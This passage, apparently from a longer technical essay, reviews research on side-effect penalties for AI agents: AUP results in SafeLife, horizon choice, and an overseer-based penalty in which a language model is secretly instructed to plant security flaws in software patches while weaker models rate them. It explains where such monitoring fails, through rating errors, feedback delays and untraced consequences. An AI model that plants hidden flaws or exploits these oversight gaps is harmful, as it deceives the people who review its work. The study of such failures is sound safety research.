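The first test of AUP with learned values in a large world used SafeLife, a game introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) to measure side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbors it has. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, but the reward doesn't depend on them. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

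*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary reward function that nobody designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained a network to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the auxiliary Q-values for a million steps and was then frozen. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty. The penalty compared each action with a single no-op and had no scale term, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during this stage.

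The table compares the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns near random cell spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

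The researchers tuned their settings only on the first task, which may partly explain why it has the best result. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and fourth tasks, but the agent with that penalty earned less reward. Near the spawners, where the grid keeps changing by itself, it usually earned nothing.

The auxiliary values used γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of 33 steps. This γ was SafeLife's default, which Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen for reasons unrelated to side effects. An agent in SafeLife loses its points if its patterns collapse, so for a far-sighted agent the expected gains and losses nearly cancel, and it learns little from exploring. A short-sighted agent protects the points it already has and gets stuck. A γ of 0.97 avoided both problems. Turner and colleagues did not vary it, so their results don't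 show whether a longer horizon would have prevented more damage or made the values too hard to learn.

A horizon of 33 steps suits these tasks because disturbing a green pattern can soon destroy it permanently, and the loss then counts on every later step. As with POWER, a move that the agent can undo changes attainable utility only a little. At γ = 0.97, with rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most 1 if the agent can undo the move in one step and 4.7 if it needs five steps, while a permanent change can reduce attainable utility by up to 33. The agent could thus push crates around with little penalty.

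Later effects hardly count. A reward 100 steps away keeps less than 5% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than a millionth, yet the penalized agent's episodes averaged about 780 steps in the task with more green cells. The penalty also would not reflect changes outside the 25-by-25 window that the agent observes, since the auxiliary reward depends only on that window. Turner and colleagues warn that the auxiliary values may not capture spatially distant effects.

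Wainwright and Eckersley designed levels to test whether an agent can tell short-term side effects from long-term ones. The agent must reach an exit through either fragile green patterns or chaotic yellow ones that soon grow back. The immediate effects look alike, so the agent needs foresight to choose well. Turner and colleagues left these levels to future work. The four tasks they used contain no off-switch and nothing like the factory machine, so their experiment is evidence about damage, not about gaining power.

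Some of their results suggest that the quality of the learned values mattered. One auxiliary function worked well and more than two worked poorly, although extra functions had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds. Auxiliary rewards built from a more detailed compression were harder to learn, and side effects usually rose with detail. The researchers suggest having the network learn the advantage over inaction directly, instead of learning two large values and subtracting them. This addresses the problem of small differences, but the training target would still depend on estimates of what happens next.

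### Overseers in place of values

Overman and Bayati avoid learning values in their main experiments. In the larger one, a language model proposes three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch has a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers secretly told the model to include. Ten instances of a weaker model each read a patch and rate how clean and safe it looks. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these ratings and those of the least thorough patch, which serves as the no-op.

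The comparison covers a single decision and the ratings have no set horizon. So if a patch would give the agent more access a month later, the penalty includes this only when an overseer happens to think of it.

After each decision, the method changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers accept, ℓ is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and η = 0.3 is a step size. With α = 0.05, a flawed patch raises λ by 0.285 and a clean one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean patches to offset one flawed patch.

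| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |

The calibration keeps the share of flawed patches close to the target, as intended, but it can't correct for poor ratings. If the ratings are off by up to σ in total, the penalty can be off by up to 2σ. Suppose flawed patches truly differ from the baseline by at least 3 points in total and each of the ten overseers can be off by 0.1. The guaranteed difference then shrinks from 3 points to 1, and the λ that guarantees safety triples. If each overseer can be off by 0.15, the guaranteed difference falls to zero and no λ is guaranteed to work.

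The calibration is also limited by the delay before anyone learns that an outcome was bad. In the experiment, the researchers had planted the flaws, so feedback was immediate. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D decisions raises the guaranteed limit on the average after t+1 decisions by at most D/(t+1). With a delay of 50 decisions, this allows the rate after 300 decisions to exceed the target by about 17 percentage points. Reducing that allowance to one point takes 5,000 decisions. A consequence that nobody traces back to the agent never affects λ. Overman and Bayati caution that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

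Their appendix contains the only experiment where attainable utilities have a horizon. An agent crosses a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the seasons repeat every 50 steps. The researchers computed the auxiliary values exactly, by value iteration rather than learning, and used only γ = 0.99. An agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 stood still for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, while the calibrated agent never waited longer than 12. Over many runs, both harmed animals on about 23% of their steps, and the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-λ agent.

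### What caution costs in usefulness

With α = 0.05, the software agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always submitting its least thorough patch, when a gain of 17 points was possible. The real loss is smaller than that gap, because some of the issues solved without oversight were solved by patches with planted flaws. Part of the loss comes from the penalty's use of absolute differences, which penalizes a patch that all the overseers rate two points better than the baseline as much as one they rate two points worse.

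Caution reduced the reward less in two text-adventure games in which the penalty discouraged unethical choices. At α = 0.10, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of choices and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and the agent lost about a quarter of its reward.

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, estimation errors also make it penalize harmless actions. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the two estimates have independent random errors of typical size 0.35, which random misses of 0.05 would produce at γ = 0.99. Although the errors average zero, the average penalty is about 0.4, not far below the 0.54 for ordering the machine. The no-op is exempt, so raising λ to deter the order makes all other activity less attractive too. In SafeLife, the agent became more conservative at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Estimation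 error need not be the cause, since Wainwright and Eckersley saw the same drift toward inaction with a penalty that counts changed cells.

Even with perfect estimates, a long-horizon comparison penalizes ordinary actions for outcomes that will probably never happen. Suppose phoning a supplier brings a 2% chance that the robot ends up with the machine. With a fifty-step wait at γ = 0.99, the raw penalty for the call is 2% of 35.5, or 0.71, which is more than the one-step comparison's penalty for ordering the machine outright. The penalty is appropriate if the 2% is right, but a value error of only 1 can add as much to the penalty as a chance of about 3% of getting the machine.

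Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study how far ahead an agent should look when its model is unreliable. In their bound, lowering the discount factor γ makes the agent miss more long-term reward, while raising it amplifies the model's errors, which are multiplied by γ/(1−γ). In small random worlds, the best γ fell as the model got worse. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, with extra reward when the cart was in a certain zone. Far-sighted agents did well when the zone stayed where the model predicted but could fail badly when it kept moving.

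Shortening the horizon where the model is poor is good advice for the agent's own task. Applied to a penalty, it would mean that the agent is penalized least for late-arriving power in the situations its designers understand least. It is probably better to keep the penalty's horizon long in those situations and accept some lost work. That will be hard to defend in practice, because the lost work is visible immediately and the power may not be visible for a long time.
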